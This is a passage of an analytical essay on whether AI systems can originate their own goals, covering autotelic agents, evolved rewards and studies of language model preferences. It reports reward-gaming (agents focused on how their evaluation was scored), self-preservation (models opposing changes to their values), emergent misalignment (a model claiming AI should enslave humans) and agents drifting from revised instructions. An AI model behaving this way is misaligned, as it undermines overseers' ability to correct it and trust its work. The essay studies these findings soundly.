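Some autotelic agents learn their goal space from experience, but Colas and colleagues point out that these agents can usually propose only goals that lie between those they have already encountered. Language lets agents propose goals further from their experience. For example, an agent that has learned the phrases "grow a plant" and "pick up a lamp" can combine them and try to grow a lamp, which is a goal it has never encountered, though it will fail to achieve it.

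It is harder to say whether a language model ever transforms its goal space. If the space includes everything that English can express, it already contained every game on the island, and nothing an English-speaking model proposed could transform it. We had the same problem deciding what an agent's old goals "implied". It helps to look for a rule that the agent actually followed and later dropped. One agent on the island had recorded as a fact that it couldn't place the rock. It later tried again, succeeded, and discovered that throwing the rock hard produced extra cubes. It had started with twelve cubes and went on to spell its name with 31. The discovery changed which projects it considered possible, but not its preference for new projects.

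Boden also requires a creative idea to be valuable, so something has to judge the results of a transformation. In an autotelic agent, the drive that ranks goals does this. A random process could add millions of goals to the playroom robot's list, but the robot would keep practising only those that brought progress.

A more radical machine might change the ranking drive itself. Suppose the robot began to choose projects by how beautiful the finished towers would be. If it did this because it learned more from beautiful towers, beauty would only be a means to learning progress. If it kept choosing beautiful towers after it had nothing left to learn from them, it might have acquired a new final goal. Gaven and colleagues' agent can't do this, because its formula for ranking goals is fixed. The design of the island agents doesn't rule it out, since no formula ranked their projects. But if they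 came to love beauty, the model could already have learned that from human writing.

### Letting a search choose the rewards

Designers don't have to choose a machine's drive directly. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied an alternative in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They distinguished reward, which an agent learns to obtain during its life, from fitness, which measures from outside how well that life went. They then searched through many possible reward functions for the one that led to the highest fitness. In symbols, they looked for the reward function r that maximises

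E[F(h)],

where h is the history of an agent that learns from r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lives on a grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness depends only on how much of the time it isn't hungry, but eating has no effect while it is thirsty. The best reward function penalised hunger more heavily when the animal was also thirsty, even though thirst isn't part of the fitness measure, so the animal learned to drink as well as eat. In another experiment, the animal can open boxes that may contain food. In one version, there is no food during the first half of its life. The best reward function still rewarded opening boxes from the start. This early behaviour might have looked like play, but it meant the animal was already good at opening boxes when food appeared.

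The search favours such rewards because the animal has limited foresight and little time to learn. An animal that understood its world perfectly could work out that it needs to drink before it eats, and wouldn't need a separate reward for drinking.

Opening boxes is rewarding to this animal whether or not they contain food, and it isn't part of the fitness measure, so it resembles a final goal. But the search selected this goal from candidates the researchers had defined, so the animal didn't originate it. Anyone who knew the fitness measure and the simulated world could repeat the search and get much the same result. Researchers could use the same method to find a ranking drive for an autotelic agent, and learning progress might turn out to be the best one, but they would then have chosen the fitness measure instead of the drive.

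### Must a machine keep itself alive to have goals of its own?

Heylighen traces all values back to natural selection, a process for which nobody wrote a fitness measure. He argues that today's AI systems have no goals of their own because they lack what living things gained from that process.

His argument begins with self-production, which biologists call autopoiesis. A living thing is a network of processes that constantly rebuilds its own parts. It needs a steady supply of food and energy to do this, and dies if the rebuilding stops. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad, which isn't true of a billiard ball. Even a bacterium changes direction when the food around it gets scarcer or poison gets more concentrated.

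Natural selection has produced animals that avoid poisonous berries by spitting out bitter ones. Heylighen calls such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because they stand in for natural selection inside the animal, rejecting the berry before it kills the animal. They can be wrong, as when a poisonous fruit tastes sweet, but natural selection eliminates animals that make such mistakes systematically. The simulated animal's reward for drinking is a simple vicarious selector. Selectors that evolved later can act further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, while foresight lets it avoid the bush. People can imagine many possible futures and choose one of them as a goal. Heylighen reserves the word "autotely" for this ability to choose goals by one's own values.

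He calls AI "allotelic", meaning that its ends come from others. If a data centre loses power, the AI running there does nothing about it, and the staff have to restore the power. At best, it can set subordinate goals that serve what a user wants. In his terms, its preferences are acquired and it has no inherent values.

The island agents' behavior partly supports his view. No user had given them a task, and they still found plenty to do. But whenever they stopped, a program sent them a message asking them to continue, and without these messages they would have stopped altogether. Some occasionally replied to several messages in a row with just a full stop each time and did nothing on the island.

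In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman connect self-production with the ability to find new uses for things. They argue that nobody can list all the possible uses of an object in advance, so no algorithm can work through them, and that only organisms can find and exploit really new ones. If they are right, a machine that runs an algorithm can set its own goals only within limits its programmers have laid down.

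Six agents on the island discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it while jumping, which the island's designers hadn't known. This shows that programmers need not foresee the uses that an algorithm finds. Roli and his colleagues could reply that the simulator's equations already implied the trick, whereas no equations imply the uses that a living thing finds in the real world. That is a bold claim about nature, and a simulation can't settle it.

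Engineers might also build machines that maintain themselves. Heylighen doesn't restrict feeling or inherent drives to biology. He thinks researchers may be able to simulate the evolution of self-producing networks, although nobody is ready to build one as complex and sensitive as an organism yet. He considers a robot that merely recharges its battery too simple, because most of its body is inert. A program that had to earn money to pay for its computing time, and would stop running if it failed, would come closer. Like an animal, it wouldn't have chosen this need, even though the need would come from a designer.

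The argument has a deeper problem, which is that an agent can be the source of a need without having created the goal of meeting it. A thirsty deer's own body makes it need water, so drinking is good for the deer and serves nobody else's purpose. But thirst is a very clear example of an inherited goal. So even if self-production makes a goal the agent's own, the agent need not have thought of that goal.

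People's most original goals often have little to do with staying alive, and some conflict with it. A hunger striker may starve for a cause that none of her ancestors had heard of. Heylighen can explain how evolution gave her the ability to care about causes, and he accepts that the stand-ins for natural selection don't always favour survival. But her need for food doesn't explain why she took up this cause. If she took it up because she thought about it, her thinking does more than her metabolism to make her the author of that goal.

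Heylighen could answer that a system with nothing at stake can't care about anything, so it can't create a goal. He may be right that nothing is good or bad *for* such a system. But an agent can pursue something that does it no good, as people do when they leave money to strangers. Someone who defines goals by behaviour, as Armstrong does, will say that a machine with no needs could also pursue something that does it no good.

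Suppose the library AI had to pay for its own electricity. If visitors bought tickets to see the moths, the AI would have a reason to protect the moths as a means of staying switched on. But if it spent its last money heating their cellar and then shut down, its need for electricity could not explain why it cared about them.

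## Where do the goals of language models come from?

The island agents all ran on the same language model, and it was unclear whether the juggler wanted to juggle or was imitating people who do. Language models learn in several stages and then receive instructions, and any of the stages or instructions could give a model something like a goal. To judge whether a goal is new, we have to know what each could have contributed.

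### From human writing to the prompt

A language model is first trained to predict human writing. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word (or part of a word). Its penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. To keep the penalty low over billions of pages, the model has to learn how both a curator and a pest controller write about moths. Because it learns to continue the writing of people with opposite goals, it would be odd at this stage to single out one of those goals as the model's own.

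Developers then train the model to answer as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. They may show it examples of good answers, ask people which of two answers is better, or have its answers checked against written principles. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) treats the assistant as the default persona produced by this training, and raises the possibility that a model's preferences belong to whichever persona it adopts. In its experiments on two models, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity predicted which of two tasks the model would choose. Strengthening the relevant activity while a model read about a task had a large effect on which task it completed. When the model was playing an evil character, strengthening the same activity made it more evil. The network may therefore have a single way of marking whatever its current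 character favours.

Many developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. For example, a model might attempt a programming problem many times and receive a reward whenever its program passes the tests.

Finally, a model can get goals from its prompt. An insurance company might tell it to sell policies, and a customer might ask the same model for help cancelling one. The prompt doesn't change the network, so a goal that comes only from the prompt is gone when the next conversation starts. Heylighen thinks language models get all their goals from prompts.

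If the library AI were a language model, its concern for moths could come from books about nature, training to be a considerate assistant, a reward for keeping fragile objects intact, or an instruction to look after everything in the building.

### Why a reward need not become the goal

It is tempting to assume that a model trained with a reward comes to want that reward. But in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the reward only controls how an algorithm adjusts the network:

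change in θ = α × R × ∇ ln p(y | x).

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the network, x is the task, y is the model's answer, and p(y | x) is the probability of that answer. The symbol ∇ gives the direction to move θ to make the answer more likely, α is a small constant, and R is the reward. An answer that earns 1 becomes more likely, while one that earns 0 leaves the network unchanged. The model doesn't have to want R or even know that it exists, just as a breeder's standards can shape a dog without the dog wanting to meet them.

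Suppose the library AI earns a reward for every record that an automatic checker accepts. It might end up wanting accurate records, the checker's approval or a high score. As long as the checker makes no mistakes, each goal leads to the same records and the same rewards, so the rewards don't favour one over the others. The AI's behaviour would reveal which goal it had only if the checker broke down and began to accept blank pages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation was scored.

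A system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the classic demonstration, with an agent trained on a video game and rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The agent still played skilfully, but in training it had never had to distinguish "get the coin" from "go right".

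### Three questions about behaviour

We can ask three questions about an aim that a language model seems to have.

The first, as in the supermarket test, is whether the aim persists when it no longer serves anything else.

We can also ask whether the aim recurs across contexts. A person who loves the sea usually loves it whether she is writing a letter or a school essay. A model that favours moths only when a prompt mentions conservation may be taking its point of view from the prompt.

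It is easier to show that the training data, the reward or the prompt accounts for the aim than to show that none of them does. Researchers can remove a set of training examples and see if the aim disappears. But the data for a large model contain far more text than anyone could read, and companies rarely publish them, so failing to find a source is weak evidence that there isn't one.

The first two questions, on persistence and recurrence, help establish that a model has a final goal. The third is about whether the goal is new, since a model could meet the first two criteria with an aim that came straight from its training.

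### Rankings that grow more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a utility function behind the choices of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. They then gave every outcome o an average utility μ(o) and a variance σ²(o), chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

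P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1.5, y has 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. Larger models also had circular preferences less often, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, one in four sets of three outcomes would be circular, but for the largest models the figure was below 1%. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

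Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value some things as means to others. They described 20 situations in which the starting point affects the chance of a good or bad result. The larger the model, the more it tended to rank the starting points as if it valued them for their likely results. This pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. So the models' rankings partly reflect the difference between instrumental and final goals.

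Some of the preferences were clearly unintended. By the researchers' calculations, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to outcomes in which their preferences would be reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues don't claim this shows that the models resist such changes. Other research has found that a model may act to preserve its trained values. That fits the finality argument, but it concerns how models keep goals rather than how they acquire them.

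Larger models had more similar preferences, even when different companies had built them. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from overlapping collections of text. That would explain how the models acquired these preferences without anyone intending it.

### Do the rankings hold up?

A model can rank outcomes consistently without wanting the ones it ranks highest, just as a food critic can rank 500 restaurants without wanting to eat at any of them. Some of the rankings also depend on how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) revisits Mazeika and colleagues' finding that models value people from different countries unequally. A similar hierarchy appeared on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but the model's scores for the countries were more uniform on a five-point scale that included one. A model that has to choose between two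 nationalities will produce some ranking even if it would prefer to treat them equally.

The wording of a choice can affect what a language model picks even when the options stay the same. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) covers 82 models that voted on a problem where individual and group interests conflict. The share of answers favouring one option was 4.3% with one description of the problem and 68.8% with a logically equivalent one.

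*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested recurrence more directly by changing the task around each choice. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no setting or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The relative utility of outcomes also varied. For the median pair, the largest ratio between their utilities across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

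Some of the shifts affected outcomes that matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other three contexts. Someone who tested only the school essay might have concluded that the model had a strong goal of protecting itself.

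People's choices also depend on context, and someone who answers differently in a job interview and a pub may still have firm goals. The stable part of the models' rankings, such as preferring to save lives over receiving money, could reflect a lasting preference, but it is also the easiest part to trace to human writing. The more surprising preferences, which would be better candidates for new goals, tend to be less stable.

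### Will a model work for what it prefers?

If a model really wants an outcome, we might expect it to try harder when more effort could help bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first measured which outcomes each model preferred, and could predict an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write competition entries, which included essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which ranked either high or low in that model's own preferences. Other AI models compared the entries without being shown the sponsor's promise.

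| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a strong effort, or none | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", or only "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when told to, so the judges could see a difference in quality. But offering a model something it ranked high had no reliable effect in any of the four tasks. These models' preferences seem to be judgements about outcomes more than goals that guide their work.

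The last row complicates this, because the models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful. So an outcome can affect how well a model works, but in this, the clearest example, developers had probably trained the models to oppose the causes that Zhou and Ackerman chose. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the models have weaker preferences of their own, since a person might write equally good applications for two charities and still care more about one.

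### Boredom and free time

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models make choices and then carry them out. In one experiment, models chose whether to do a task a certain number of times or twice that number. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or writing numbers as Roman numerals, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors or crossword clues. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models tended to choose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

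Wang and colleagues conclude that many such preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies want to sell models that do tedious work, so they have no obvious reason to train models to avoid it. But a preference can come from training even if nobody wanted it. The human writing that models learn from is full of complaints about boring work. The tedious tasks also had answers that could be wrong, whereas there is no single correct metaphor, so a model that had learned to avoid mistakes might choose a shorter list of Roman numerals even if it didn't mind the work. Researchers could test this by giving the model a tool that guarantees correct answers. If the preference disappeared, it would have been only a means of avoiding mistakes.

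The researchers also gave the models "free time". When asked to write whatever they liked, the 20 models produced 400 essays, and an AI labelled 336 of them contemplative. Memory was the most common topic, followed by attention. When the models had a computer and web search, their interests diverged. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

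Wang and colleagues then wrote questions designed to elicit the kind of text the models had produced in their free time. Nearly every model preferred answering these to answering any category of real question from Quora, which shows that the preference recurs in a different experiment. However, both experiments favour the kind of text a model is most inclined to produce, so they may be measuring the same writing habit, and a habit of writing about a subject doesn't necessarily reflect a goal.

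Removing the task does not remove every outside influence either. An invitation to enjoy some free time suggests what sort of thing to do, since people have written a great deal about how they spend theirs. The island agents' character file raises a similar doubt about their games. To find out which preferences existed before models learned to act as assistants, researchers would have to test earlier versions of the networks, and Wang and colleagues had no access to those earlier versions.

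### When narrow training changes a whole character

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave harmful advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to programming. Such a broad change would have been hard to guess from the training task. On a selected set of questions, the model gave answers of this kind about 20% of the time, whereas the original model never did.

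In a second version of the training examples, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was the same, but the model didn't become broadly hostile. A plausible explanation is that a malicious character would secretly give someone dangerous code, so the first version of the training strengthened that character as a whole. The model had already learned from human writing what else such a character might say.

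Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regular pattern in changes of this sort. Let p be how often a model shows the trained behaviour on the kind of task it was trained on, and let q be how often it shows that behaviour elsewhere. For many different training settings, the results fell close to a line

Φ⁻¹(q) = a + bΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts each proportion into a position on a normal curve. Models from different families, including Qwen and Llama, followed nearly the same line. Changing the length or speed of training mostly moved a model along it, so unsafe behaviour spread less mainly because the model had learned less of it in the first place. Training only the later layers of the network lowered the slope b, which kept much of the trained behaviour but reduced its spread.

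The spread also depends on the prompts used in training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that training a model without a special prompt can widen the spread of what it later learns under other prompts. This happened when the first round of training had brought the model's internal representations of the characters closer together.

A hostile model of this kind shows fairly strong recurrence, since its hostility appears in conversations about unrelated subjects, though only in a minority of its answers. But the hostility came from its makers' data, even though it surprised them. Researchers can cause it by adding certain examples, prevent it by altering the users' requests, and partly predict how far it will spread.

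### When a means outlasts its end

Language models might also acquire a goal as Mill's miser did, by pursuing something first as a means and then for its own sake, which researchers call intrinsification. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) looked for early signs of this in a simulated investment fund. The prompt told an agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Since no stock served both goals, the agent's purchases showed which one it was following.

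The researchers ran each agent with and without distractions and compared the share of its budget that it invested in line with its goal. The drift score was the drop in that share, so a fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2. In some runs, the agent received news articles and emails from colleagues that contained arguments for the other goal but no orders to change. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Agents drifted much less when told to pursue "one and only" one goal.

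In other runs, the agents had to pursue one goal temporarily, as a step towards the other, and then switch. For instance, an agent might make money first so that it could reduce emissions later. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents kept pursuing the temporary goal after they were supposed to switch.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with newer models. Every model except GPT-4o-mini, an older one included for comparison, resisted the news and emails almost perfectly for 30 rounds. But newer models that took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted often continued in the same direction. After a temporary phase of 32 rounds, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to its proper goal within ten rounds of taking over.

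Most of the other models identified the proper goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the prompt told the models to use their whole budget. It looks more like neglect than the adoption of a new final goal, since an agent that had come to value low emissions for their own sake would presumably have used the new money to pursue them too.

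In another experiment, the researchers replaced the instruction to maximise profits with one to minimise emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on maximising profits. Their aim outlasted the original instruction, so it passes a simple version of the persistence test. But the models could still see the record of their earlier trades, and Arike and colleagues had found that agents become more inclined to continue existing patterns as that record grows. Allport's banker kept his love of the sea after he left his ship, but a fresh copy of the model without the record wouldn't have the aim, because nothing inside the network had changed.

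Unless developers train the network further, any goal that a language model might reach by thinking lasts only as long as it remains in the conversation or in notes that the model reads later. An agent with good notes could keep a goal for a long time, but it would lose the goal if someone deleted the notes.

### Can a model make its trained values its own?

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic explains its reasons for the values it wants Claude to have, and hopes that Claude will examine those values and endorse them as its own. Anthropic argues that everyone's character comes from somewhere, so training doesn't by itself stop a model's values from being its own. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec is more restrictive. It tells models not to pursue additional goals as ends in themselves.

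The obvious objection to Anthropic's hope is that training also produces a model's endorsement of its values. If developers train a model on a document that describes it as agreeing with certain values, we would expect it to agree whether or not it has examined them. Anthropic accepts this and doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the company chose the right values.

The objection to relying on a model's endorsement of its values is that developers can train the endorsement directly and repeat the training until they get it, which makes their position a little like that of Mele's goddess. The objection can't just be that the endorsement has causes, because people also learn some of their standards for judging their upbringing from that upbringing. We would learn more from a model that was free to disagree. Suppose developers trained several copies of a model on different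 values but taught each copy the same methods of criticism. If every copy endorsed the values it was given, we would learn little from the endorsement. If most of them rejected the same few values for similar reasons, their thinking would seem to have contributed to their judgments.

A model can endorse a value without creating it. A model that thinks carefully about honesty and decides to keep it may have made honesty its own in Frankfurt's sense, but its developers still supplied the content of that value.

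### Unintended isn't the same as from scratch

Language models clearly acquire preferences and tendencies that nobody planned, such as GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities and the hostility of the model trained on insecure code. It is less clear how many of these are final goals, since some change with the wording of a question and others have no effect on how hard a model works.

Makers can give a model a goal without intending to or even noticing. Langosco and colleagues didn't intend their agent to run to the right, but they had placed every coin there. To be from scratch even in the modest sense, then, an unintended goal must also come from the model's own thinking.

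None of these experiments traces a final goal to a model's own thinking in this way. Researchers could try by giving identical copies of a model the same material about moths, letting only some of them reflect on it at length, and keeping the prompts free of hints about what to value. If the copies that reflected came to protect moths even when they had to give up something else, and kept doing so when it brought no other benefit and in settings unlike the original one, their thinking would be part of the explanation. The researchers would still have to check whether the model had started with a general concern for rare animals, because the copies might only have worked out what that concern implied.
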